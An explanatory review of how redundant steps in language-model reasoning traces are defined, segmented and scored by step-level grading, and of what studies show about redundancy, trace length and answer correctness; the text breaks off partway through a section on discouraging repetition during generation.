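# Redundant steps in chain-of-thought reasoning: their effect on correctness and how step-level grading scores them

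## What counts as a redundant step in a reasoning trace?

Many large language models write out their working before answering a problem in mathematics or logic. This working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A step is one unit of the trace, such as a line, a sentence or a short paragraph. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey of the field, divides each case into the query (the problem and any accompanying documents), the trace and the answer.

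Outcome grading, the simplest way to grade a solution, checks only the answer. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) complain that most evaluations of mathematical reasoning check nothing else. This misses two kinds of flaw. A solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step, which makes it a false positive solution, or all its steps can be correct but some don't help reach the answer.

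Researchers use step-level grading to catch both. Each step gets its own label or score, and an aggregation rule, such as taking the lowest or the average, combines the step scores into one score for the solution. The grader may be a person, a language model following written instructions, or a process reward model (PRM), a model trained to score steps. Developers use PRMs to pick the best of many candidate solutions and to give feedback to a model in training.

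A redundant step, loosely, is a correct step that does not advance the solution. Most of the trouble is in the word "advance".

### The kinds of redundancy, and which ones people dispute

A trace may open by restating the problem. It may also repeat a result that it already contains. *CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace in which Kimi-K2-Thinking, an open-source reasoning model, works out that the largest of four integers is 59 and then writes "Thus answer: 59" over and over. Reasoning can also go in circles. In another trace from the paper, DeepSeek-R1 is asked when a phone clock reading 3:52 will next show the digits 2, 3 and 5 once each, and it keeps returning to whether the phone displays 3:52 or 03:52.

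Redundant steps can also be irrelevant remarks, abandoned attempts (where the model starts a method and drops it), or checks of a result that the trace has already reached. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5 label the steps of 21 models by function, repetition and needless clarification made up 10 to 20% of steps in each of four domains, from programming to the natural sciences.

An irrelevant remark is clearly redundant, but it is less clear whether restating the problem is. Xia and colleagues found that one family of models, Abel, got high redundancy scores because its solutions often began by restating the problem, which they describe as meaningless for solving it. Li and colleagues have a separate category for analysing the question, and in their worked example they keep the restatement among the steps that the answer needs.

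Abandoned attempts raise a different difficulty because many contain mistakes. Xia and colleagues classify a mistaken step as wrong and reserve "redundant" for correct steps. In *ATTNPO*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) tell annotators to call a step redundant if it contains errors and makes no progress. They label relevant, correct exploration outside the main line of reasoning "uncertain". They also used only problems that a small model solved at least seven times in eight, because exploration on harder problems can look redundant and still contribute to the solution.

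Checks are the most disputed kind of step. Under the instructions of Nie and colleagues, a check is redundant if the reasoning was already right, and necessary if it exposes an error or adds a missing justification. The label therefore depends on the check's result, which can't be known beforehand. This is reasonable for labeling a finished trace, but it is poor evidence that the model should not have checked. Li and colleagues also treat a check that merely affirms a result as skippable, though they suggest, based on where redundant steps occur, that redundancy in the middle of a trace may help the model retain context.

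### Three definitions

Under the most direct definition, a step is redundant if a grader reads it and judges that it makes no progress. Xia and colleagues built their grader, ReasonEval, on this idea, with one label for correct steps that don't help solve the problem. This method doesn't require a model to solve the problem again, and it also works on traces that end in a wrong answer. But the definition is vague. When Nie and colleagues had three leading language models label the same steps, agreement was only moderate, even on easy problems. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.59 for traces from one model and 0.64 for traces from another.

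Under the definition by removal, a step is redundant if the right answer survives without it. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, remove steps from the end. They stop the trace after step 1, then after step 2 and so on, and each time force the model to answer at once. The shortest opening part from which it answers correctly is the critical prefix. If that prefix has k steps and the whole trace has N, the redundancy ratio is

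ρ = 1 − k/N.

If the first 4 steps of a 20-step trace suffice, the ratio is 80%, because the other 16 steps are redundant. The ratio is defined only for traces that end in the right answer. The same paper also describes leave-one-out deletion, in which the experimenter removes one step, keeps the others, and counts the step as critical if the answer changes. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead scores each step by what it adds. A step earns credit only if it raises the model's confidence in the right answer above every earlier level, and otherwise it earns zero.

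Whether a step can be removed always depends on which model has to finish the answer. A strong model may manage without a step because it can do that work without writing it out. Zhai and colleagues distinguish whether the model generated a step in vain from whether it still needs the step to reach the answer, and claim to measure only the latter. The ratios were lower when a different model had to answer from the same prefixes.

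Under the definition by dependence, a step is redundant if no later step in the text logically depends on it. *DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2025) represents a solution as a graph, with a node for each conclusion and an arrow from each conclusion to any that build on it. A solution is "logically closed" if every node except the final answer has at least one arrow leaving it. One problem in the paper is to count the integers k from −300 to 300 for which 2 log(x − 1) = log k has exactly one real solution. A solution that wrongly states that there are two roots for every k, then identifies the single valid root and answers 300, is correct but "imperfect", because no later step uses the wrong statement. The paper applies this standard only to the solution a model presents to its user and accepts dead ends in the thinking before it.

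Counting only unused steps can miss most of an abandoned line of reasoning. If the line has three steps, each of the first two is used by the next, so only the last counts as unused. Catching all three requires working backwards from the answer and keeping only the steps it depends on. Li and colleagues combine a similar dependence test with a model's judgement. They look for the shortest chain of steps from which, in GPT-5's judgement, the answer follows, and their redundancy ratio is the share of steps outside that chain.

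### A worked example

Suppose 3 pens cost 2 pounds, and a model is asked what 12 pens cost. It writes the seven steps below. The two removal columns assume a strict reader who does no arithmetic, so the remaining text must still include the calculation of every number used to reach the answer of 8. The reader gives the final answer separately, as in the truncation test.

| Step | Judgement | Removal: delete it alone | Removal: cut from the end | Dependence |
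|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | disputed | redundant | needed | needed |
| 2. 12/3 = 4 | needed | redundant | needed | needed |
| 3. 4 × 2 = 8 | needed | needed | needed | needed |
| 4. Remarks that pens are often blue | redundant | redundant | redundant | redundant |
| 5. Checks that 8/12 = 2/3 | disputed | redundant | redundant | redundant |
| 6. Repeats 12/3 = 4 | redundant | redundant | redundant | redundant |
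| 7. Answers 8 | needed | redundant | redundant | exempt |

Two to four of the seven steps count as redundant by judgement, six by single deletion, four by cutting from the end and three by dependence.

Step 1 is kept when steps are cut from the end only because it comes first. Deleting it alone changes nothing, because the query still states the problem. Under the dependence test, its redundancy depends on whether step 2 takes the 12 and the 3 from step 1's restatement or directly from the query. The table follows Zhang and colleagues, who treat a statement drawn from the query as an ordinary starting node with arrows leaving it.

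Steps 2 and 6 show the problem with deleting one step at a time. Deleting either one leaves the other to supply the 4, but deleting both leaves the 4 in step 3 with no source. So six steps can each be deleted alone, but only five can be deleted together, and which of the two divisions counts as redundant depends on which the experimenter deletes first. Zhai and colleagues describe leave-one-out deletion as giving an upper bound on the share of truly indispensable steps. That holds if "indispensable" means that the step can't be deleted on its own. In the pen trace, the test marks one step as critical, but the strict reader needs at least two.

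The same thing happens in real traces. Li and colleagues analyze a 21-step trace in which DeepSeek-R1 adds up the first nine positive multiples of 5. The model gets 225 from one formula, gets 225 again from another, and then confirms the total several more times. Their shortest chain keeps eight steps, including the second calculation but not the first. Their rules add a shortcut past an earlier approach whenever the model turns to an alternative, so the first calculation is left out as redundant even though it is correct.

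Step 5 is redundant by dependence because no later step uses a number from it. A graph of conclusions doesn't record whether the model answers 8 partly because the check succeeded. If step 3 had contained the error 4 × 2 = 6, the check would have failed and a correction would have built on it, so step 5 would not have been redundant by either judgement or dependence.

The strict reader also needs more steps than a real model. Any current model could answer the pen question without writing out any steps, so its critical prefix would be one step, the minimum under Zhai and colleagues' measure. The redundancy ratio would then be 6/7 (86%), compared with 4/7 (57%) for the strict reader.

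### Where one step ends and the next begins

All these counts depend on how the trace is split into steps, and *TRACES* (2026) finds no consensus on what a step is. It lists four approaches, which are splitting by token or sentence, splitting at delimiters such as blank lines, splitting at points marked by the model's special tokens or its uncertainty, and asking a model to split the trace. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of work splits at blank lines. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) does too, citing the line-separated steps in PRM800K, a large set of solutions that people labelled step by step. It acknowledges that explicit tests of such rules remain limited.

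How a trace is divided into steps changes the result even in the pens example. If steps 4, 5 and 6 are merged into one paragraph, the trace has five steps, of which one is redundant by dependence, and the redundant share falls from 43% to 20% with the same wording. If the remark about blue pens is on the same line as 4 × 2 = 8, the combined step counts either as useful or as mixed, and Nie and colleagues' annotators must label a mixed step "uncertain". Zhai and colleagues split traces at blank lines and before sentences that open with words like "So" or "Wait", then merge any piece shorter than 12 words into the one before. Their rule would merge "Pens are often blue", which has four words, into the preceding step.

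Other rules increase the count. Nie and colleagues always separate a passage that opens with "Wait" or "Let me double-check" from the text before it, because such passages often contain redundant checks and are easier to penalise on their own. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses a language model to split the trace and instructs it to give every repetition its own step, preserve checks and hesitations, and never merge similar steps. *StepWiser* (2025) starts a new chunk wherever the purpose shifts, for instance from solving to verifying or to a side-note. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* instead splits by a fixed token budget, regardless of meaning, so a calculation and its check can fall in the same step.

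When a language model splits a trace into steps, *Reasoning Jury* warns that the boundaries shift from one run to the next and that the model may alter the text. Li and colleagues avoid the rewriting by having GPT-5 return only a list of which pieces to merge or split. They report that the number of steps was 94.1% stable over three runs, though the boundaries can move even when the number stays the same. Bad boundaries can also lower a solution's score unfairly. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes PRMs penalising valid partial steps because the cut fell in an awkward place.

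A trace with few steps can still be long. In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) give two solutions to 147 + 264 + 189 + 200. One takes 13 terse steps and 242 tokens, and the other takes 6 steps and 348 tokens. The second looks more concise by step count, even though half of its steps are double-checking. Among the correct solutions they sampled, the one with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps only 33.95% of the time.

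## Are solutions with more redundant steps more often wrong?

In the most direct comparison, solutions with wrong answers got higher redundancy scores than solutions with right ones. Xia and colleagues had ten models from the Abel, WizardMath and LLaMA-2 families write 100 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and scored every step with ReasonEval. They attribute the difference to models making more unproductive attempts when they are uncertain how to solve a problem.

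The model's uncertainty may cause both the aimless steps and the wrong answer. In that case, a model that left out the aimless steps would still get the problem wrong. But the aimless steps themselves could also cause the wrong answer, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

The measurement is also weak. The evidence is a box plot, and the text gives no figure for the size of the gap. The version of ReasonEval used for scoring is poor at spotting redundancy. Given one solution with a redundant step and one without, it ranks them correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A solution's redundancy score is the highest score among its steps, so long solutions have more chances to score high. If the grader wrongly gives a high score to 5% of useful steps, a solution with 5 steps, all useful, has a 23% chance of looking redundant, and one with 15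 useful steps has a 54% chance. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, this could explain some of the gap.

Style also affects the redundancy score. The Abel models tend to restate the problem, and a single restatement at the start can set the score for the whole solution. This explains why Abel scores higher than other models, but it doesn't explain a gap between Abel's right and wrong solutions, unless Abel restates more often on problems that it then fails.

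These models were also weak by today's standards, with accuracies between 7% and 31% on MATH. Their solutions were limited to 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments), far fewer than reasoning models write.

### Long traces and redundant traces

For reasoning models, there is more evidence on length, which is much easier to measure than redundancy. Zhai and colleagues sampled three traces per problem from each of four models, using 150 problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. They sorted each model's 450 traces by length into ten groups of 45 and computed each group's accuracy.

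| Model | Shortest tenth | Best tenth | Ninth tenth | Longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% (third and fourth) | 62.2% | 44.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% (third) | 51.1% | 24.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% (fourth) | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100% (second) | 68.9% | 84.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 and the small model distilled from its traces are much less accurate on their longest traces. Zhai and colleagues interpret an unusually long trace from either one as a sign that the model is struggling. QwQ and Qwen3 write long traces whatever the problem, so length is a weaker sign for them. Qwen3 got all 45 traces right in its second-shortest group, 31 in its ninth and 38 in its longest, so Zhai and colleagues go too far in calling its accuracy "essentially flat". Its accuracy doesn't fall steadily, but it drops by nearly a third before partly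 recovering in the longest group. With 45 traces per group, that recovery of seven traces could be chance.

However, the reported lengths conflict with the paper's cap of 8,192 tokens per trace. Qwen3's longest tenth has a reported mean of 8,898 words, and a word takes at least one token. The word counts may really be token counts, since the paper gives DeepSeek-R1's overall mean length as 1,106 in both units, but 8,898 tokens would also exceed the cap. The accuracies by length also imply that Qwen3 got 365 of its 450 traces right, while the paper's main results give 314. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the two figures are 320 and 261. The length analysis may have used a separate run with a higher cap, which would explain both mismatches, but this is a guess.

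If the cap applied to DeepSeek-R1, it may account for part of the drop in accuracy in the longest tenth of traces. A trace that hits the cap stops before the model has answered, so it counts as wrong, and it is necessarily among the longest. DeepSeek-R1's longest tenth averages 4,525 words. Mathematical text can easily take 1.5 or more tokens per word, which would put many of these traces close to the cap. The paper doesn't report how many traces hit it. The cap is a much less likely explanation for the ninth tenth, where traces average only 2,580 words and accuracy has already fallen to 62.2%. DeepSeek-R1's long traces are therefore probably less accurate, but the 44.4% accuracy in the longest tenth may overstate the difference.

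Even a clear relationship between length and correctness would not show whether solutions with more redundant steps are more often wrong, since a trace can be long simply because the problem needs many steps. Human annotators who read long traces for *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) judged 73% of the reasoning useful on average.

Zhai and colleagues compared seven subjects within MATH-500 and found that the subjects with longer traces tended to have lower redundancy ratios. This held for all four models, with rank correlations between −0.68 and −0.79 (−1 would mean that the two orderings are exactly reversed). But the ratio is the share of a trace that is redundant, and the amount of redundant text can grow even as that share shrinks. DeepSeek-R1 averages 299 words in prealgebra, with a redundancy ratio of 74%, and 1,608 words in counting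 and probability, with a ratio of 65%. That is very roughly 220 redundant words against 1,050. Whether the counting and probability traces are "more redundant" depends on whether one means the share or the amount.

Nor can these ratios show whether wrong solutions are more redundant than right ones, because only right ones have a ratio.

### Harder problems bring longer traces and more mistakes

All the comparisons so far pool different problems, which can create a correlation that doesn't exist among problems of equal difficulty. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones right, regardless of how much it writes, but usually writes more on hard problems. Of its 100 short traces, 80 are on easy problems and 20 on hard ones, so 76 + 10 = 86 are right. Of its 100 long traces, 20 are on easy problems and 80 on hard ones, so 19 + 40 = 59 are right. Short traces are 27 points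 more accurate overall, even though length makes no difference on either kind of problem. The same can happen with redundant steps if the model writes more of them on hard problems.

Another analysis by Zhai and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much of DeepSeek-R1's decline this explains. MATH-500 grades its problems from Level 1 to Level 5. When Zhai and colleagues kept only the traces that were no longer than the median for their level, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.6%. Since the median splits each level in half, about 72% of the discarded traces must have been right, a gap of about 16 points. Without separating the levels, the shorter half of all DeepSeek-R1's traces has an accuracy of 88% and the longer half 71%, a gap of about 17 points. The official difficulty level therefore explains very little of the gap. But five levels are a coarse measure, and two Level 4 problems may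 differ a lot in how hard they are for a particular model. Any traces that hit the cap also fall in the longer half under both comparisons.

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 traces per question from each of four reasoning models and excluded traces that ran past the length limit. They then divided the questions into equal thirds by difficulty, measured by how often the model got them right. With R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on competition mathematics, right traces averaged 4,900 tokens and wrong ones 13,700 on the easiest third, compared with 14,400 and 15,800 on the hardest third. Right answers to hard questions were therefore slightly longer on average than wrong answers to easy ones, so trace length is a poor guide to correctness unless we know how hard the question was.

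Within each third of the mathematics problems by difficulty, correct traces were shorter than wrong ones for every model that had both kinds. But on the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, correct traces were as long as wrong ones for one model and slightly longer for the other three. Some correct answers to hard multiple-choice questions are presumably lucky guesses, which would obscure any difference in length. Longer reasoning could also help on hard science questions.

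### Comparing traces of the same problem

The best way to control for problem difficulty is to compare traces that one model wrote for the same problem. Hassid and colleagues compared the shortest, the longest and a random trace from the 20 for each problem. The table shows average accuracy over three sets of 30 competition problems.

| Model | Shortest trace | Random trace | Longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|
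| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Difficulty can't explain these gaps. A token cap can't either, because the comparison excludes unfinished traces. For three of the four models, most of the gap comes from the longest trace doing worse than a random one. QwQ's shortest trace beats a random one by only 2 points, while its longest is 12 points worse. This looks more like a sign that unusually long traces are more likely to be wrong than a general advantage of brevity.

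It is still a result about length. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, come closer to redundancy. They collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, on 300 competition mathematics questions and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. For each trace they took three measurements:

- its length in characters;
- the "review ratio", which is the share of the text that checks, restates or rewinds earlier material without advancing;
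- the "failed-step fraction", which is the share of steps that belong to lines of reasoning the model abandoned.

Language models did the labelling for the last two. To remove the effect of the question, the authors subtracted the question's average from each measurement, did the same with correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and correlated the differences. A trace with 30% review on a question where the model averages 20% counts as ten points above average, whether the question is easy or hard. The authors dropped questions that a model always or never got right, because correctness doesn't vary on them.

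Correct traces were generally shorter and contained less review. The review result is more relevant to redundancy, because typical redundant steps restate or re-check earlier work. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more often right on mathematics when it reviewed more, and some DeepSeek models did better on easier mathematics questions with more review or longer traces. The "review" label covers both useful and unnecessary checks, so a model that catches real mistakes by reviewing will show the opposite pattern from one that re-reads correct work.

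The failed-step fraction was the only measure that correlated with wrong answers in all ten models and both subjects. "Failed" here means only that the model abandoned that line of reasoning, and Feng and colleagues note that a trace can end in a wrong answer without any failed steps. Some abandoned steps contain errors, so ReasonEval's labels would class them as wrong rather than redundant. Others are correct explorations that led nowhere. The failed-step fraction counts both, so a strong correlation between it and wrong answers can't be attributed to redundancy alone.

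The authors report their correlations mainly as coloured grids with stars for statistical significance. With 1,000 traces, even a correlation of 0.06 is significant at the usual 5% level, so a star doesn't mean the correlation is large. A test in which they sampled 64 traces per question and picked the one with the lowest failed-step fraction gives a better idea of the size. On AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics competition, this beat picking at random by a useful margin of roughly 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model.

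This selection test picks among finished traces without changing them, so it isn't causal evidence, although Feng and colleagues present it as such. The gain shows only that the failed-step fraction predicts right answers, which the correlations had already shown.

Hassid and colleagues found a similar pattern with a cruder measure, counting words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively" as signs of backtracking. In mathematics, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces averaged 95 of these words when correct and 352 when wrong. Much of this difference comes from length, since longer traces contain more of every word. Among traces of similar length, correct ones still had fewer backtracks in almost all cases, with DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics as the exception. But these comparisons again mix different problems, so difficulty may again affect the result.

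Even a perfect comparison of solutions to the same problem can't show that redundant steps cause errors, because models tend to stop once they reach a high-confidence answer. Suppose a model tries one approach after another, and each has a 50% chance of working regardless of earlier failures. The model answers as soon as one works, but after three failures it gives up and guesses wrong. It will be right 87.5% of the time, with an average of 0.57 failed attempts in its correct traces and exactly 3 in its wrong ones. Failed attempts therefore predict wrong answers almost perfectly, even though deleting them and letting the model continue would leave each new attempt's chance of success at 50%.

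Real models may well do worse than this imaginary one, if a failed attempt makes the next more likely to fail. Feng and colleagues found little or no link between correctness and how early the first failed step came. This is weak evidence against such an effect, since we might expect earlier failures to do more harm if they spoiled everything after them. An experiment that edits the traces would be a much better test.

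### Right answers with wrong steps

Among solutions that reach the right answer, the redundant ones might also be more likely to contain a wrong step, which checking only the final answer would miss.

Xia and colleagues used ReasonEval to estimate the false positive rate, the share of solutions with the right answer that contain a mistake. The estimates ranged from 16.5% for WizardMath-70B to 40.6% for a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. More accurate models didn't always have lower rates. A newer 7-billion-parameter WizardMath model solved 31.0% of the problems, compared with 18.7% for WizardMath-70B, but had almost the same false positive rate. People checked two models' solutions by hand and found rates similar to ReasonEval's, 29.2% compared with 29.8% for one model and 28.3% compared with 31.3% for the other. However, Xia and colleagues had used these checks to help choose ReasonEval's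 cut-off, so the agreement is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems.

These rates don't show whether redundant solutions are more likely to contain hidden mistakes. Suppose that, of 100 solutions with correct final answers, 20 contain a wrong step and 50 are redundant. Of the 20 with a wrong step, 10 could be redundant, or 18 could be. The false positive rate is 20% either way. Testing for a link would require grouping solutions with correct answers by redundancy and comparing their error rates, preferably within the same problem.

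The result would also depend on how redundancy is defined. When a solution contains a wrong step and still reaches the right answer, the answer often didn't depend on that step. The definition by dependence counts such a step as redundant, so a link between redundancy and hidden mistakes partly follows from the definition. ReasonEval uses separate labels for "wrong" and "redundant", so the link would have to come from other steps in the solution.

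Zhai and colleagues describe the long tails of QwQ's and Qwen3's traces as idle, adding nothing to the solution but introducing no errors either. They infer this from the fairly high accuracy of those models' long traces, but a wrong step that doesn't change the final answer wouldn't lower accuracy.

Some correct answers contain extra material. In *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, Xu, Diao and colleagues tried to predict wrong answers by looking for contradictions between five traces of the same question. They examined 53 questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly and consistently but that their method had flagged. In 14 of them, the cause was extra but correct information in some of the traces.

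## Does deleting redundant steps change the answer?

Removing redundant steps should make answers more accurate if those steps cause mistakes, and should change nothing if they have no effect. Most experiments test this by editing a finished trace and asking a model to answer from what is left. A few instead change how the model writes the trace.

### Cutting a trace short

To find the critical prefix of a trace, Zhai and colleagues cut it after step k, insert the marker that normally ends the model's thinking, and add "The final answer is" with an empty box. The model has at most 64 tokens to fill the box, so it has little room to reason further. If the trace has more than 30 steps, they try only 30 cuts, spaced roughly evenly. The first k that produces the right answer is k\*, the length of the critical prefix.

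One problem states that log x² is defined for x < a or x > b, and asks for a + b. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps. The first step works out that x can be any number except 0, which makes a and b both 0, and the model answers correctly if forced to stop there. So k\* = 1, and the redundancy ratio is 1 − 1/86, or 98.8%. In the other 85 steps, the model rederives the same result many times and discusses which kind of logarithm the problem uses. By contrast, in a 45-step trace that converts a number between bases, every cut before the last step gave a wrong answer, so k\* = 45 and the ratio is 0%.

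Zhai and colleagues ran the test with the same four models and 150 MATH-500 problems as in their length analysis, plus 60 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Of the 2,520 traces, 1,880 ended in the right answer. In the table, "own" means the model read its own prefixes, and "outside" means GPT-4o-mini read them.

| Model | Problems | Average steps | Median k\* | Redundancy (own) | Redundancy (outside) |
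|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 12.0 | 1 | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 21.3 | 2 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 1 | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 46.1 | 1 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 5.5 | 1 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 32.4 | 5 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 16.4 | 1 | 90.6% | 33.5% |
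| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 61.6 | 1 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

When the models read their own prefixes, redundancy ranges from 61% to 93%, and the median critical prefix is a single step in six of the eight rows. Zhai and colleagues attribute the redundancy to training rewards that ignore length. Some traces needed much longer prefixes, and Qwen3's critical prefix on MATH-500 averages 9.1 steps even though its median is 1.

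Models differ in redundancy partly because they write traces of different lengths. At least one step is always needed (k\* ≥ 1), so a 5-step trace can be at most 80% redundant, while a 50-step trace can reach 98%. On GSM8K, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B needs 1.5 steps on average and Qwen3 needs 1.1. Their redundancy ratios differ by 23 points, mostly because Qwen3 writes three times as many steps.

Redundancy is lower on the hardest problems. Between Level 1 and Level 5 of MATH-500, it falls from 71.5% to 58.9% for DeepSeek-R1, from 94.7% to 84.7% for QwQ, from 93.9% to 82.6% for Qwen3, and from 73.1% to 46.1% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek-R1's ratio rises to 74.9% at Level 3 before dropping, although the paper describes the decline as steady. DeepSeek-R1's average critical prefix, the part of the trace the model needs, grows from 1.6 steps to 19. Harder problems have longer traces, but the critical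 prefix grows faster than the rest.

These percentages are less precise than they look. As a robustness check, Zhai and colleagues varied the rule for merging short steps and recomputed DeepSeek-R1's redundancy on MATH-500. They got about 76% with every rule, including the one that gives 69.0% in their main results. They describe the figures as matching and don't explain the seven-point gap.

With the outside reader, the range falls to between 31% and 60%. The drop is largest for Qwen3, which Zhai and colleagues attribute to Qwen3's familiarity with its own style of writing. Qwen3 may also be better at mathematics than GPT-4o-mini, and so able to finish more of the work without writing it out. The outside reader's figures for Qwen3 are also doubtful because a trace-by-trace comparison of the two readers on MATH-500 includes only 48 of Qwen3's 314 correct traces, and the paper doesn't say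 what happened to the others.

### What an early right answer shows

A model that answers correctly after one step might have answered correctly after none. The test starts at k = 1, and Zhai and colleagues report no run in which the model answers from the problem alone, so we can't tell whether the first step contributed anything. If the model could already produce the answer, a high ratio shows that the problem was easy for that model, but is little evidence of the quality of the steps.

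Longer reasoning is still useful overall, because the model also has to deal with problems where its first answer would be wrong. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 problems right if it answers at once, and 80 right, including those 50, if it reasons at length. Of its 80 correct traces, 50 have a critical prefix of one step, so the median critical prefix is one step. But stopping every trace after one step would cut accuracy from 80% to 50%.

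The real figures allow for a loss of this kind. QwQ got 332 of 450 MATH-500 traces right, or 74%. A median critical prefix of one step means only that at least half of those, 166 traces or 37% of the total, had the right answer after one step. Accuracy after one step could be much higher than 37%, partly because some traces that ended wrong may have started right. The redundancy ratio can't be used to measure it, since it leaves out every trace that ended wrong.

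The experimenters also know the right answer when they search for k\*, and they stop at the first prefix that produces it, even if a longer prefix would produce a wrong answer again. A model deciding when to stop can't do this because it doesn't know the right answer. In a separate test on 120 correct traces per model, readers needed at least the first half of each trace to get 75 to 85% of the answers right.

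Zhai and colleagues also tried a simple stopping rule, which ends the trace as soon as two consecutive steps mention the same final number. On 450 DeepSeek-R1 traces, it removed 68% of the words, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. DeepSeek-R1 often repeats an intermediate number just before the last calculation, so the rule ended those traces before they reached the answer. A different rule might do much better, but redundant text is clearly harder to find during reasoning than afterwards.

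### Deleting one step at a time

Zhai and colleagues also ran their leave-one-out test on these problems, telling the model each time that a step was missing. The answer changed for 80 of 8,507 deleted steps on MATH-500 and 125 of 3,042 on GSM8K. The highest share for any model was 8.9%, while none of the 698 deletions for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K changed the answer. They conclude that more than 90% of individual steps are dispensable.

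This is true of each step on its own, but it doesn't follow that you can delete 90% of the steps at once. As in the pen example, when two steps state the same result, you can delete either one but not both.

A more basic problem is that deleting a step can leave its result in the trace, even when no step repeats another. If step 5 calculates 12 × 8 = 96 and step 6 begins "Taking 4 from 96", deleting step 5 leaves the 96 in place. The end of the trace usually states the answer too. When Zhai and colleagues showed a reader only the last 5% of QwQ's traces, the reader got every answer right. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, readers who saw only the ending were right at least 96% of the time. A reader who can copy the answer from the ending will rarely need any earlier step, so we should expect to find very few critical steps even if the model needed the deleted ones to work out the answer.

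### Deleting many steps at once

In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older model that writes short traces, solve GSM8K problems. They removed the final answer from each trace, deleted several steps at once, and had the model answer again from what was left.

They chose which steps to delete either at random or with two small language models. They used the models to look for steps that were nearly identical to the one before, had little to do with the question, used many predictable words, or barely changed the meaning of the text so far. They added these criteria one at a time, so each of the last three rows below includes the deletions in the row above it.

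| Steps deleted | Share of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 0% | 82.0% |
| Random | 30% | 76.9% |
| Random | 50% | 66.7% |
| Near-copies of the previous step | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| Also unrelated steps | 17.1% | 84.4% |
| Also wordy, predictable steps | 21.7% | 84.5% |
| Also steps with little progress | 72.5% | 76.7% |

Random deletion lowered accuracy, so the model does use its trace, even though single deletions in other models' traces almost never changed the answer. Deleting near-copies raised accuracy by 2.4 points. This is some of the most direct evidence that repetition does harm, because the experiment removes only the repetition.

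However, the gain is small, about 32 more right answers if Lee and Yu used GSM8K's standard test set of 1,319 problems. Some of it may also come from giving the model a second attempt. The 82.0% is the accuracy of the model's original answers, while every other row gives the model a second attempt, and Lee and Yu report no run in which it answers again from its complete trace. Accuracy fell to 80.1% when they removed only the last step, which suggests that a second attempt doesn't help much by itself, but removing that step may have hidden a benefit from the second attempt.

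Deleting the steps that made little progress brought accuracy well below the original. Lee and Yu infer that such steps connect the others and can't simply be removed. This seems plausible, though the run deleted nearly three quarters of all steps, and some of them were bound to matter. The reported token savings are also odd, because this run removed only 11% of the tokens, while the previous run removed 20% with far fewer deletions. If the step count is right, deleting 72.5% of steps by these criteria still lowered accuracy less than deleting half at random, so the criteria do identify steps that matter less than average.

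The full method, PACE, deletes only the near-copies and unrelated steps, and a language model rewrites the wordy and slow steps more compactly. On GSM8K, this saved 31% of tokens and accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.1%. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, it saved 53% and accuracy went from 70.3% to 69.9%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it saved 44% and accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.6%. These results show that the traces used more words than necessary, but the rewritten steps may still have been useful, since the rewriting was meant to preserve what they said.

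### Discouraging repetition while the model writes

Deleting a step from a finished trace doesn't change the later steps, so it can't show whether repetition led the model into a loop or a mistake. Testing that requires preventing the repetition during generation and letting the model continue from there.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Informativeness Search for Effective and Efficient LLM Reasoning*, filtered out repetitive steps during generation by searching over possible next steps. The model writes two candidate continuations for each of three partial solutions, and the search keeps the best three of the six. A novelty filter compares the three-word sequences in each candidate step's conclusion with those in earlier conclusions. If the overlap is too large, the candidate gets a score of −100, which in practice rules it out.

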